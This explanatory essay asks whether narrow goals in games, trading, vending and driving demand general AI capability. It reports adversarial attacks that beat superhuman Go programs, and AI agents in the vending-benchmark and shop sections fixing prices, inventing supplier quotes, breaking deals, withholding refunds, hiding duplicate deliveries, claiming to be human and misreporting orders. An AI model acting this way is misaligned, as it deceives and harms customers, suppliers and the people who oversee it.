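Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same training method, network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, except that they scaled the random variation used for exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also dropped a shortcut that an earlier Go program had used, which relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference. This isn't true of chess, because pawns only move forwards.

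AlphaZero's developers trained a separate copy of it for each game. A network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. "AlphaZero" can therefore mean either a training method that works for several games or one of the players it produced, each of which was trained for a single game.

If we judge generality by how much a system can learn, the training method is fairly general among board games, but a chess program that has finished training is not, because it no longer learns. Even the training method needs exact rules and unlimited restarts, which a shopkeeper doesn't have.

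### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

Opponents are part of a game player's environment. A program that trains only against itself faces opponents with the same habits and blind spots, so it may never encounter some situations that a different opponent could create.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, but they lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by leading it into unusual positions that it badly misjudged. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

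A program can have an excellent average result and still lose every game to some opponent. Let $D(o)$ be how often a program with policy $\pi$ meets opponent $o$, and $V^{\pi}(o)$ its expected result against that opponent. Then

$$\text{average} = \sum_o D(o)\,V^{\pi}(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o V^{\pi}(o)$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a program that meets 1,000 opponents equally often, always beats 999 of them and always loses to the other has an average score of 0.998 but a worst-case score of −1. In self-play, the program may never meet the kind of opponent that beats it, so it would have no losses of that kind to learn from.

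*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. One was to start some of the practice games from positions like those in which KataGo had lost. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original opponent, but after further training that opponent won 92% of their games. KataGo's developer kept adding examples, but a stronger version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to a newly trained opponent, even when running 65,536 simulations per move.

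The next defence had nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained an attacker to beat the program and then trained the program to resist it. The final program could reliably beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games when the program used a moderate amount of search. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and the new program also lost to similar attacks.

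These defences did stop attacks that the program had already met, and they made some new attacks harder to train or less effective when the program searched more. But the program did not seem to learn the general idea behind the attacks. Human players find the variations much alike and about equally easy to answer, but the program had to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it gives the program little reason to explore positions that its own style never produces.

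The programs therefore surpassed people at Go without understanding something that an amateur can easily learn. A program can beat nearly every ordinary opponent without that understanding, but needs it if winning means beating anyone who studies its weaknesses. This supports Davis's point about stepping back from the game, since the human experts who copied the attack exploited a flaw they had come to understand.

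### Finding a diamond in Minecraft

Minecraft is a much larger game than Go. Players walk around a three-dimensional world made of blocks, gather materials and turn them into items using more than 350 recipes. Every game can start in a new, randomly generated world with no edges, but the general rules stay the same. For example, diamonds are always deep underground and take an iron pickaxe to dig out.

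Danijar Hafner, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, used this task to test a learning program called DreamerV3. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the first version of the experiment in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published a revised account in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

DreamerV3 trains three networks together. The world model predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward it will receive, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn mainly from sequences of about fifteen steps that the world model generates, so each hour in the real game can provide many hours of simulated practice.

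The goal was to find a diamond, but the reward covered more than that. In each game, the agent received +1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, starting with a log, a plank and a stick and ending with an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The reward also fell by 0.01 for each unit of health the agent lost and rose by 0.01 for each unit it recovered.

Rewarding the intermediate items makes the task much easier to learn. Suppose an untrained agent had a one-in-ten chance of reaching each item after obtaining the one before. It would obtain all twelve in one game out of a trillion, so it might never earn a reward if only the diamond counted. With a reward for every item, it would earn something in one game out of ten and could then improve step by step. But whoever chooses the items has to know how to get a diamond.

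The researchers also simplified the controls. They offered 25 actions, including ready-made ones for crafting items, so the agent did not have to drag objects around a menu with a mouse. They also made blocks break faster. In the ordinary game, a player may have to hold a button down for hundreds of steps to break a block. If an untrained agent picks one of 25 actions at random at each step, its chance of picking the right one 400 times in a row is

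$$\left(\tfrac{1}{25}\right)^{400} < 10^{-559}$$

Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button, which a person does without thinking, is not what makes Minecraft interesting. But the example illustrates Roitblat's objection that reward can only select among actions an agent already produces.

Each agent practised for 100 million steps. At twenty steps a second, this is about 58 days of game time, though the published paper gives about 100 days. The researchers ran 64 copies of the game at once, and training took about nine days on a single graphics processor. According to Scientific American (2025), an expert human player finds a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes.

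The researchers repeated DreamerV3's whole training process ten times, and all ten agents found at least one diamond, while three other learning programs never found any. But in the 2023 version of the experiment, agents at the end of training found a diamond in only 0.4% of games. They still regularly completed most of the task, collecting about nine of the twelve rewards on average.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks while stopping some of the training signals from shaping its world model. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and much less on learning to predict rewards. The agents pursued a simple goal, but much of the knowledge they used came from a separate task, predicting their surroundings. This fits Byrnes's argument that perception needs its own training signal.

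Like AlphaZero, DreamerV3 is most general as a training method. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. Hafner and colleagues left it to future research to build a single world model that covers many of these domains.

Other Minecraft agents have replaced practice with different kinds of help. Before DreamerV3, researchers trained an agent called VPT on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on 720 graphics processors for nine days. Voyager, which is based on a language model, relies on commands that programmers wrote for the game, such as one that explores until it finds a given resource. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that learns the diamond task entirely from recorded play, without practising in the game itself. It uses ordinary mouse and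 keyboard controls, and a fixed sequence of prompts guides it from one subtask to the next.

### A small specialist and a language model play Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 game for the Game Boy, the player explores a fictional region, catches creatures and trains them for battles. The main aim, to beat eight gym leaders and then the Champion, is easy to state, but the game takes a person many hours and includes mazes, puzzles, shops and conversations. Unlike Minecraft, it has the same map and story every time.

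Pokemon Red is also hard to learn by trial and error. According to *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents have made tens of thousands of decisions in a single session and completed only a small fraction of the game. Researchers therefore also reward smaller achievements, as in the diamond task. This practice is called reward shaping.

Even with this help, an agent may learn something its designers didn't intend. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that agents often get stuck in loops, open menus repeatedly, or wander without making progress. It also reports that earlier agents had beaten the first two gyms with heavy reward shaping and specially prepared observations. Mudireddy and Patibandla's system rewards progress at several levels and includes measures to discourage loops. They trained it to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass outside the first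 town and win the first battle against a rival. Even modest tasks like these, from the first few minutes of a game, can take a lot of engineering.

A program trained for a single game can get much further. A team led by the engineer David Rubinstein reported in 2025 that a network with fewer than ten million parameters had finished Pokémon Red. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The small network needed extensive practice and rewards that people had designed for progress in this game, but it did not need to read English or know anything about the world outside the game.

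Google's technical report on its model Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a language-model agent that finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version of Pokémon Red, in about 813 hours, and in about 406 hours on a second attempt. The model had not practised the game millions of times beforehand, but it had learned from a vast amount of text, which probably included guides to Pokémon. It could also understand the characters' instructions.

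The language model also had outside help. An independent developer built the software that connected it to the game, and changed that software during the first attempt. The software converted information from the game's memory into text, because the model had trouble reading the screen. It also let the model call on copies of itself, with special instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

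The small network can finish Pokémon but can't write a letter or play chess. The language model can do both, and most of what it knows has nothing to do with Pokémon. How well the two play Pokémon is therefore a poor measure of how general they are. The small network shows that a player can finish the game without general capability if it can practise at length, and the language model shows that broad knowledge can replace much of that practice.

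### Small games that nobody has practised

If practice lets a specialist succeed in a large game, even a small game might be demanding without practice. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with a collection of small turn-based games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The games take place on a coloured grid and offer only a few kinds of action. They come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

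*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the games. The score takes account of how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything gets little credit. A score of 30% does not mean that the system won 30% of the games. The foundation tests systems on an unpublished "semi-private" set of games.

| System | Date | Test set-up | Score |
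|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | Semi-private games | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Semi-private games | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private games, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the foundation's April revision of its paper and was the best among leading models at the release. The foundation published the score for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and both scores for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

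A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses it to compare them like for like. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing its context, the information available to it at each step. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day, so the difference between them is due to the set-up, not improvement over time.

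OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has saturated the test, meaning it has hardly any room left to improve, and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that the model has artificial general intelligence; both statements can be true. The scores are strong evidence that a model can work out small unfamiliar games quickly, at least with good support for managing its context. They are weaker evidence about whether it could run a business for a year, where the rules change and it can't start over.

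The games are demanding even though each one is narrow, with fixed rules, a small grid and few possible actions. A programmer who had studied one of them could probably write a short program to win it, and a network could probably learn to win it by practising millions of times. Neither program would need general capability or be much use in a different game.

A combination lock shows the difference that practice makes. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 possible codes. Someone allowed to try them all can open it without insight. Someone with only five tries has to look for clues, such as a worn digit or a birthday written on a calendar. The lock, the goal and the possible actions are the same for both people, but the second needs to know more about the world.

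Chess could become a similar test if the player had never seen the game and had to discover how the pieces move, what ends a game and which endings count as wins. To play well within a few games, that player would need abilities that Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not need. Both programs had the rules from the start, and AlphaZero also had an enormous number of practice games.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore requires generality because the rules are unfamiliar and the system has had no practice with them. How much generality it requires also depends on the system's earlier experience. A language model that has never seen the hidden games may still have seen similar ones, for example by training on many generated games. The more closely that experience resembles the test, the less we can infer from the score about how the system would cope with something new.

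## What does the goal of making money demand in different settings?

Making money, like winning a game, is a goal that people pursue in very different settings. A dealer on a stock exchange, an investor choosing shares and a shopkeeper need to know different things to make money.

### A dealer with two prices

A market maker is a dealer who always offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. If one person sells to the dealer at 99.50 and another buys from the dealer at 100.50, the dealer earns 1.00 without predicting anything. The risk is that several sellers arrive before any buyer does, leaving the dealer with shares whose price may fall.

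Avellaneda and Stoikov derive the dealer's best prices in two steps, beginning with what the shares are worth to someone who already holds some. Let $s$ be the market price, $q$ the number of shares held, $v$ the variance of the price per unit of time, $T-t$ the time left in the trading session and $g$ the dealer's aversion to risk. If the dealer simply kept the shares until the end, the uncertainty about their price would be as unwelcome as a certain loss of

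$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,q^2\,v\,(T-t)$$

Because $q$ appears squared, the eleventh share adds more risk than the first did. The highest price at which the dealer would want an eleventh share, and the lowest at which it would part with the tenth, are therefore both below the market price. The midpoint between them is

$$r = s - q\,g\,v\,(T-t)$$

and the distance between them is $g\,v\,(T-t)$.

A trade at either of these two prices would leave the dealer no better off, so the second step adds a profit margin. The model assumes that orders from other traders reach the dealer at a rate of $Ae^{-k\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the dealer's price and the market price, $A$ is the rate at zero distance, and $k$ measures how fast orders thin out further away. A wide margin earns more per trade but brings fewer trades. A dealer who didn't mind risk would earn, on each side, an average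 amount proportional to $\delta e^{-k\delta}$, which is largest when $\delta = 1/k$. Risk aversion lowers the best margin slightly, to $\frac{1}{g}\ln(1+\frac{g}{k})$. With one margin on each side, the total gap between the two prices is

$$g\,v\,(T-t) + \frac{2}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g}{k}\right)$$

Suppose the market price is 100, the dealer holds 10 shares, $g = 0.1$, $v = 4$, half the session remains and $k = 1.5$. The midpoint of the dealer's two prices is $100 - 10 \times 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 98$, and the gap between them is $0.2 + 1.29 = 1.49$. The dealer offers to buy at about 97.25 and to sell at about 98.75. Both prices are below the market price because the dealer has too many shares. In the model, buyers would then arrive about 400 times as often as sellers, and the holding would soon shrink. A dealer with no shares would quote 99.25 and 100.75.

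Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the method in 1,000 simulated sessions for each of three levels of risk aversion. They compared it with a simpler rule that keeps the same average gap but centres it on the market price, whatever the dealer holds.

| Risk aversion $g$ | Average profit, full method | Spread of profits (standard deviation) | Average profit, simpler rule | Spread of profits (standard deviation) |
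|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.6 | 8.7 | 68.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |

The simpler rule earned about 40% more on average at the highest level of risk aversion, but only slightly more at the other two. The full method's profits varied less at every level. A dealer who cared only about average profit could ignore how many shares they held, so in this case an even simpler policy is enough for the narrower goal.

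Two formulas are enough because the model leaves out most of the detail of a real exchange. As *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) points out, the model has no minimum price step, no queue of earlier orders at the same price, no order sizes and no fees. It also lets the dealer change prices constantly at no cost and ignores the risk of trading with better-informed people. These omissions can produce unrealistic results, as in the worked example, where the dealer offers to sell at 98.75 when the market price is 100. On a real exchange, somebody would usually be bidding more than that already, so the offer would trade at once instead of waiting for a buyer.

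Even within the model the solution is approximate, and *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) calls it an open problem whether the original quotes are admissible, meaning that they satisfy the model's mathematical conditions. That paper solves a version that limits how many shares the dealer may hold. Other researchers have added richer patterns of orders and better-informed traders. Each addition makes the program longer, but people still choose the share, estimate $v$ and $k$, notice when those estimates stop being accurate, and decide when to switch the program off. Richens and Everitt's theorem on changing conditions describes a simpler form of the kind of problem people face when the estimates stop being accurate.

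### Language models in live markets

An investor faces a much wider environment than a market maker, since an election, a drought or a factory fire can change what a company is worth. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You had 21 language models manage portfolios for 50 days. The prices were live, so no model could have seen the outcome in its training data. Each model received prices, news and a list of its holdings, and decided how much of its money to put into each of several American stocks or into contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Models with high scores on LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, did not reliably earn more. *AI-Trader* (2025), by Fan, Yang and colleagues, tested six models on American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and also found that general ability did not automatically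 lead to good trading.

These results are weak evidence that ability doesn't matter, because luck swamps skill over such short periods. Suppose a trader's results relative to the market vary with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Over 50 of the year's 252 trading days, the standard deviation is

$$20\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{50}{252}} \approx 8.9\%$$

Over 50 days, a trader good enough to beat the market by 5% a year would gain about 1% from skill. If 21 traders had equal skill and independent luck, the best would typically finish that period about 17 percentage points above the average. A ranking after 50 days therefore mostly reflects luck, and it could hide a real advantage for the more capable models.

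There is also reason to expect the advantage to be small, because a share's price already reflects what other traders have worked out. A trader profits only from knowing or noticing something they missed, so the more able the other traders are, the more ability a given profit requires. A model that reads a company's accounts as well as the best analysts would earn nothing extra if those analysts had already bought or sold. The same model could be very useful in a business where most rivals hadn't done this kind of reading.

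### A simulated vending machine

Running even a tiny business takes a wider mixture of skills. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Their *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars, and charged them two dollars a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, have the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. A second program stood in for the people who would do the physical work, and a language model wrote the suppliers' replies. Each product had hidden values for its usual sales, its normal price and how strongly customers reacted to a higher one. Sales also varied with the weather, season and day of the week.

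Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the money plus the value of unsold stock at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. One person who worked for five hours with no preparation reached $844. But in its worst run Claude sold nothing and finished with $476. It treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

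In its best run, the same model tracked how fast each product sold and detected that sales rose at weekends. It evidently had the skills it needed, but it kept using them sensibly for months only in some runs. Backlund and Petersson chose a job made of simple parts to test this consistency, which they call long-term coherence. They found no clear link between the breakdowns and when an agent's working memory filled up.

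Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the simulated world harsher. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or substitute other goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable firms go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The agent still starts with $500, but now it has a full year and is scored only on its final bank balance. The table gives the scores of five recent models, including three that Andon Labs added in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

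| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Models have improved quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000, more than rival models of its time. According to Andon Labs, the best models work at a steady rate through the whole year and find cheap goods by haggling or looking for better suppliers. The company estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model makes a quarter of that, though the $63,000 is an estimate and not the result of a person playing.

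A model that knows the test can also do worse than its abilities suggest. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a usual level of sales, a reference price and a sensitivity to price. Knowing roughly how the simulated customers worked should have made the job easier, but the model bought too little stock, in orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also haggled weakly, suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and came twelfth.

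### A stock-control rule as a competitor

We can't tell from this whether a shop needs a general agent, because a much simpler program might do as well. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its agents ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. The researchers based the simulated customers on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, stock could expire, and each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan.

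The competitor was a program built from textbook stock control. It uses an old result about how much to order when demand is uncertain. If running out of an item loses a profit of $c_u$, and each unit left over costs $c_o$, the best stock is large enough to cover demand with probability

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If each missed sale of an item loses 3 yuan of profit and each unsold unit costs 1 yuan, the stock should meet demand with probability 3/4, so the item should run out in about one period in four. The program estimated demand from the previous 30 days, refilled the machines every week, favoured products that sold, and tested small price changes.

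| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Stock-control rule | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every agent made money in every run, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule. The others made mistakes that a simple program would avoid. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that wasn't selling and ordered 80 more. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out four units of an item when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Most agents also earned less per day near the end than near the beginning, but changes in the weather and their stock make it hard to tell whether they failed to learn.

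The rule earns a good profit from these machines even though it can't write a letter or haggle, so a program with no general capability can make money here. But people had narrowed the business beforehand. Every product was in a catalogue at a fixed cost, every order arrived on time, and the records were complete. In Vending-Bench 2, the same rule couldn't buy any stock, because it would have to find a supplier, read the supplier's reply and recognise a bad offer. The two tests have the same goal and nearly the same customers, and differ mainly in how much of the world outside the machine the operator has to deal with.

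GPT-6.1 Sol finished with almost 50% more than the rule did, so a higher target may require more than the rule can do. But Shi and colleagues compared the agents with only one such rule, and a more elaborate program might close the gap. They also report that running GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much as running DeepSeek's model, for about 2.9 times the growth in assets.

### Shops with real customers

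Project Vend, a shop run by an AI agent in Anthropic's office, lost money in its first phase. Anthropic reports that staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and that it once claimed to be human. Anthropic and Andon Labs adjusted the set-up and used a newer model for the second phase, and loss-making weeks became much rarer.

The improvement did not carry over to every setting. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had one agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's office and a second agent act as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. According to Futurism, purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish ruined the business.

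Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by August 2025. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000 but no profit figure. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and Andon Labs would place orders and fill the machines for a fee when an agent asked. The agents therefore had to know what to ask for, but did not have to do the physical work themselves.

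The company's largest experiment is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that they care more about finding out what such an agent can't yet handle than about the shop's profit. Luna chose the goods (books, candles, snacks), negotiated with suppliers, advertised for staff and interviewed them. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a report in the New York Times. Rent alone would account for $30,000 of that, and a new shop often loses money in its first months even with a competent owner, so the loss by itself is weak evidence of how well Luna ran the shop.

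Luna's mistakes are more informative. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* describes a day when nobody came to work because Luna had got the rota wrong, and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan for a job in the shop. In an interview, Luna also claimed to have ordered products that the shop didn't have. It offered to send an employee an advance through a payment service where it had no account, and posted another employee's salary where colleagues could read it. Most of these errors concern ordinary facts that no one would think to put in a retailing manual, such as where people live and who can read a message.

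Three employees made up for many of the gaps. They opened the shop, stocked the shelves and watched for thieves. One of them, Kaia Rivera, said that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things, and that an AI manager with no humans around it wouldn't work. The shop's results therefore depend on both Luna and its staff. A profit in the fifth month could come from a better model or from employees who had learned when to step in.

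### What agents do when only profit counts

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, so honesty and customer satisfaction affect the score only if they affect the money. Several models treated them that way, particularly in the Arena, a version in which agents with vending machines at the same location can compete, trade and write to each other.

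Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182, which TechRepublic connects with this conduct, came from the version without competitors. In the Arena, which has competitors, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400, according to TechFeed.

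Dishonesty has not consistently gone with higher profit. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that it found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 towards suppliers or rivals, though the model still joined price cartels. It earned much less than its predecessors, which suggests that honesty reduced its profit. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers, making up price histories to use in bargaining, and still earned less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. Andon Labs found no collusion by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7.

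A model may also treat the business as a game in which bluffing is acceptable, as it is in poker, because the suppliers are programs and nobody loses money. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that its customers were not real, so a model's conduct in the simulation may not match how it would treat a person. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs instead suggests that models misbehave when their training rewarded misbehaviour, and find ways to justify it to themselves.

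Luna's founders also gave it a single directive, to turn the money into a profitable business, but Entrepreneur describes it as an extremely soft employer. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". An agent told to make a profit can be ruthless or indulgent, depending on what it learned before receiving the instruction, who is writing to it, and perhaps whether it believes those people exist.

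### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In a 2023 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI by asking it to make money. He would give a system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to research a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve some steps, open a bank account and sign documents. Suleyman offered this as a modern replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because he thought what a system could do mattered more than what it could say.

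The test's goal is easy to check, and any method is allowed, so a tester doesn't have to decide beforehand which abilities count as intelligence. But a single success could be luck. A gambler who stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one ends up with $1 million one time in ten, without needing any ability. No sequence of fair bets can reach $1 million more often than that, because the average result would then be more than the original stake. If a system succeeded in six attempts out of ten, gambling couldn't plausibly explain it.

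Measuring success as a multiple of the starting sum can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in Vending-Bench 2, over thirty times the starting sum, while Suleyman asks for ten times. But one machine can sell only so many drinks, and a second $500 wouldn't have doubled the profit. Making a small sum grow quickly is easier than finding a use for a large one. A specialised trading program might also pass if the rules allowed trading, so it matters that Suleyman specified a retail business.

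Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closest to carrying out his idea. Three models each started five real businesses and chose what to sell. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and a website (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). People could not help the agents. The agents could not send unsolicited messages and had to offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

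After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon's made one sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all of them, so over three days the scoring favoured caution over enterprise. Few people could make a new business profitable in that time either. A failure in Suleyman's version would be just as hard to interpret, since most capable people given $100,000 would not have a million a few months later.

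Repeated success would be much better evidence. If a system could do this with different products and in different countries, without fraud and with people only signing forms, it would be hard to deny that it had wide abilities. These conditions matter more than the amount of money. For example, a person who picked the product and found the factory would already have done much of the work the test is meant to measure.

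### The comparison with companies

Companies seem to show that something with a single simple goal can be very capable. A large manufacturer may measure its success in one number, yet it does chemistry, lobbies governments, trains apprentices and runs ships. Anyone who thinks a narrow goal must lead to narrow abilities has to explain how such a company can do all this.

The company has general capability because it employs people. Its chemists learned chemistry at school and university, for their own reasons, and most could do other work if the company closed. The company gave them a purpose and a salary, but not their general capability. Companies are therefore good evidence that people can direct general capability towards a narrow goal, but poor evidence that pursuing the goal produces it. Luna's general abilities likewise came from Claude's earlier training, not from running the shop.

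A company can also hire people with the capabilities it lacks, such as a lawyer to explain a new law. This makes it unclear who must have the abilities a business requires. The two formulas for setting prices may earn a trading firm's income while its staff choose the markets, repair the software and talk to regulators. The firm needs general capability to make money, but its pricing program doesn't. To judge an agent by the business it runs, we have to subtract what employees, suppliers and designers contributed, and nobody has measured that for most of the shops described here.

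Employees also restrain a company. A buyer whose manager wants lower prices may refuse to invent a competing offer because they think lying is wrong, or because they could lose their job or be sued. Employees care about other things even when their company tells them to care only about profit. An AI agent that does the buying alone has no colleague who might object, so any such restraint has to come from its training, its other instructions, or someone who reviews its emails before they are sent.

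## Does a short list of actions make a task narrow?

A short list of actions does not necessarily make a task narrow. An agent that runs a shop can write any message, while a driver has only a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake. The driver's goal is also simple, to arrive safely. But a driver may come across a flooded underpass, a funeral procession or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and has to deal with all of them using the same three controls.

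A juror has only two possible verdicts, but choosing between them may take some understanding of blood tests, company accounts and a witness's motives. If ten yes-or-no facts bear on a case, they can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. A policy gives a verdict for each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible policies, which is more than $10^{308}$. In general, $a$ actions and $n$ distinguishable situations allow $a^n$ policies. Adding a third verdict would raise the number of possible policies to more than $10^{488}$, while adding an eleventh fact instead would raise it to more than $10^{616}$.

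Most of those policies are absurd, and a good one can be very short. A lift door also has two options, and the rule "close unless something is in the way" covers nearly every case. How much a system must know depends on how many features of the situation affect which action is best, and we can't learn that from the list of actions.

A short list can still limit what a system can do to the world. A juror can't redesign the prison, and a car can't negotiate a contract through any sequence of turns and stops. But even this limit depends on what the actions are connected to. A telegraph key can only be up or down, but an operator can use it to order a shipload of steel because the line reaches someone who can fill the order.

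### Operational design domains

Engineers make driving easier for a machine by choosing where and when it will drive. They call these conditions the system's operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering association SAE in defining it as the operating conditions the system was specifically designed for. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another drives only within a marked area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

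The industry grades automation by levels. A level 4 car drives itself, but only within a limited domain. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard, describes the level 5 domain as unlimited, so a level 5 car can operate everywhere. "Full self-driving" can refer to either level, though their requirements are very different.

A domain on a real road has no walls around it. Let $D$ be the set of states inside the domain. In chess, every legal move from a chess position leads to another chess position, so if $D$ contains all the positions, then for every $s$ in $D$ and every legal move $a$,

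$$\sum_{s' \in D} P_{ss'}(a) = 1$$

On a road, the sum is below 1 because a water main may burst or a lorry may shed its load whatever the car does. The car then faces conditions its engineers didn't plan for, even if it hasn't moved.

For this reason, under guidance from the University of York, the car must drive safely within the domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. It can do so by handing control to a person or by reaching what engineers call a minimum risk condition, such as stopping out of the way. If its makers can't demonstrate enough safety within the domain, they may need to restrict the domain further.

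The car can handle many unexpected situations by stopping, without having to identify what went wrong. This works only if the car detects that something is wrong and stopping there is harmless.

### How Waymo narrows the road

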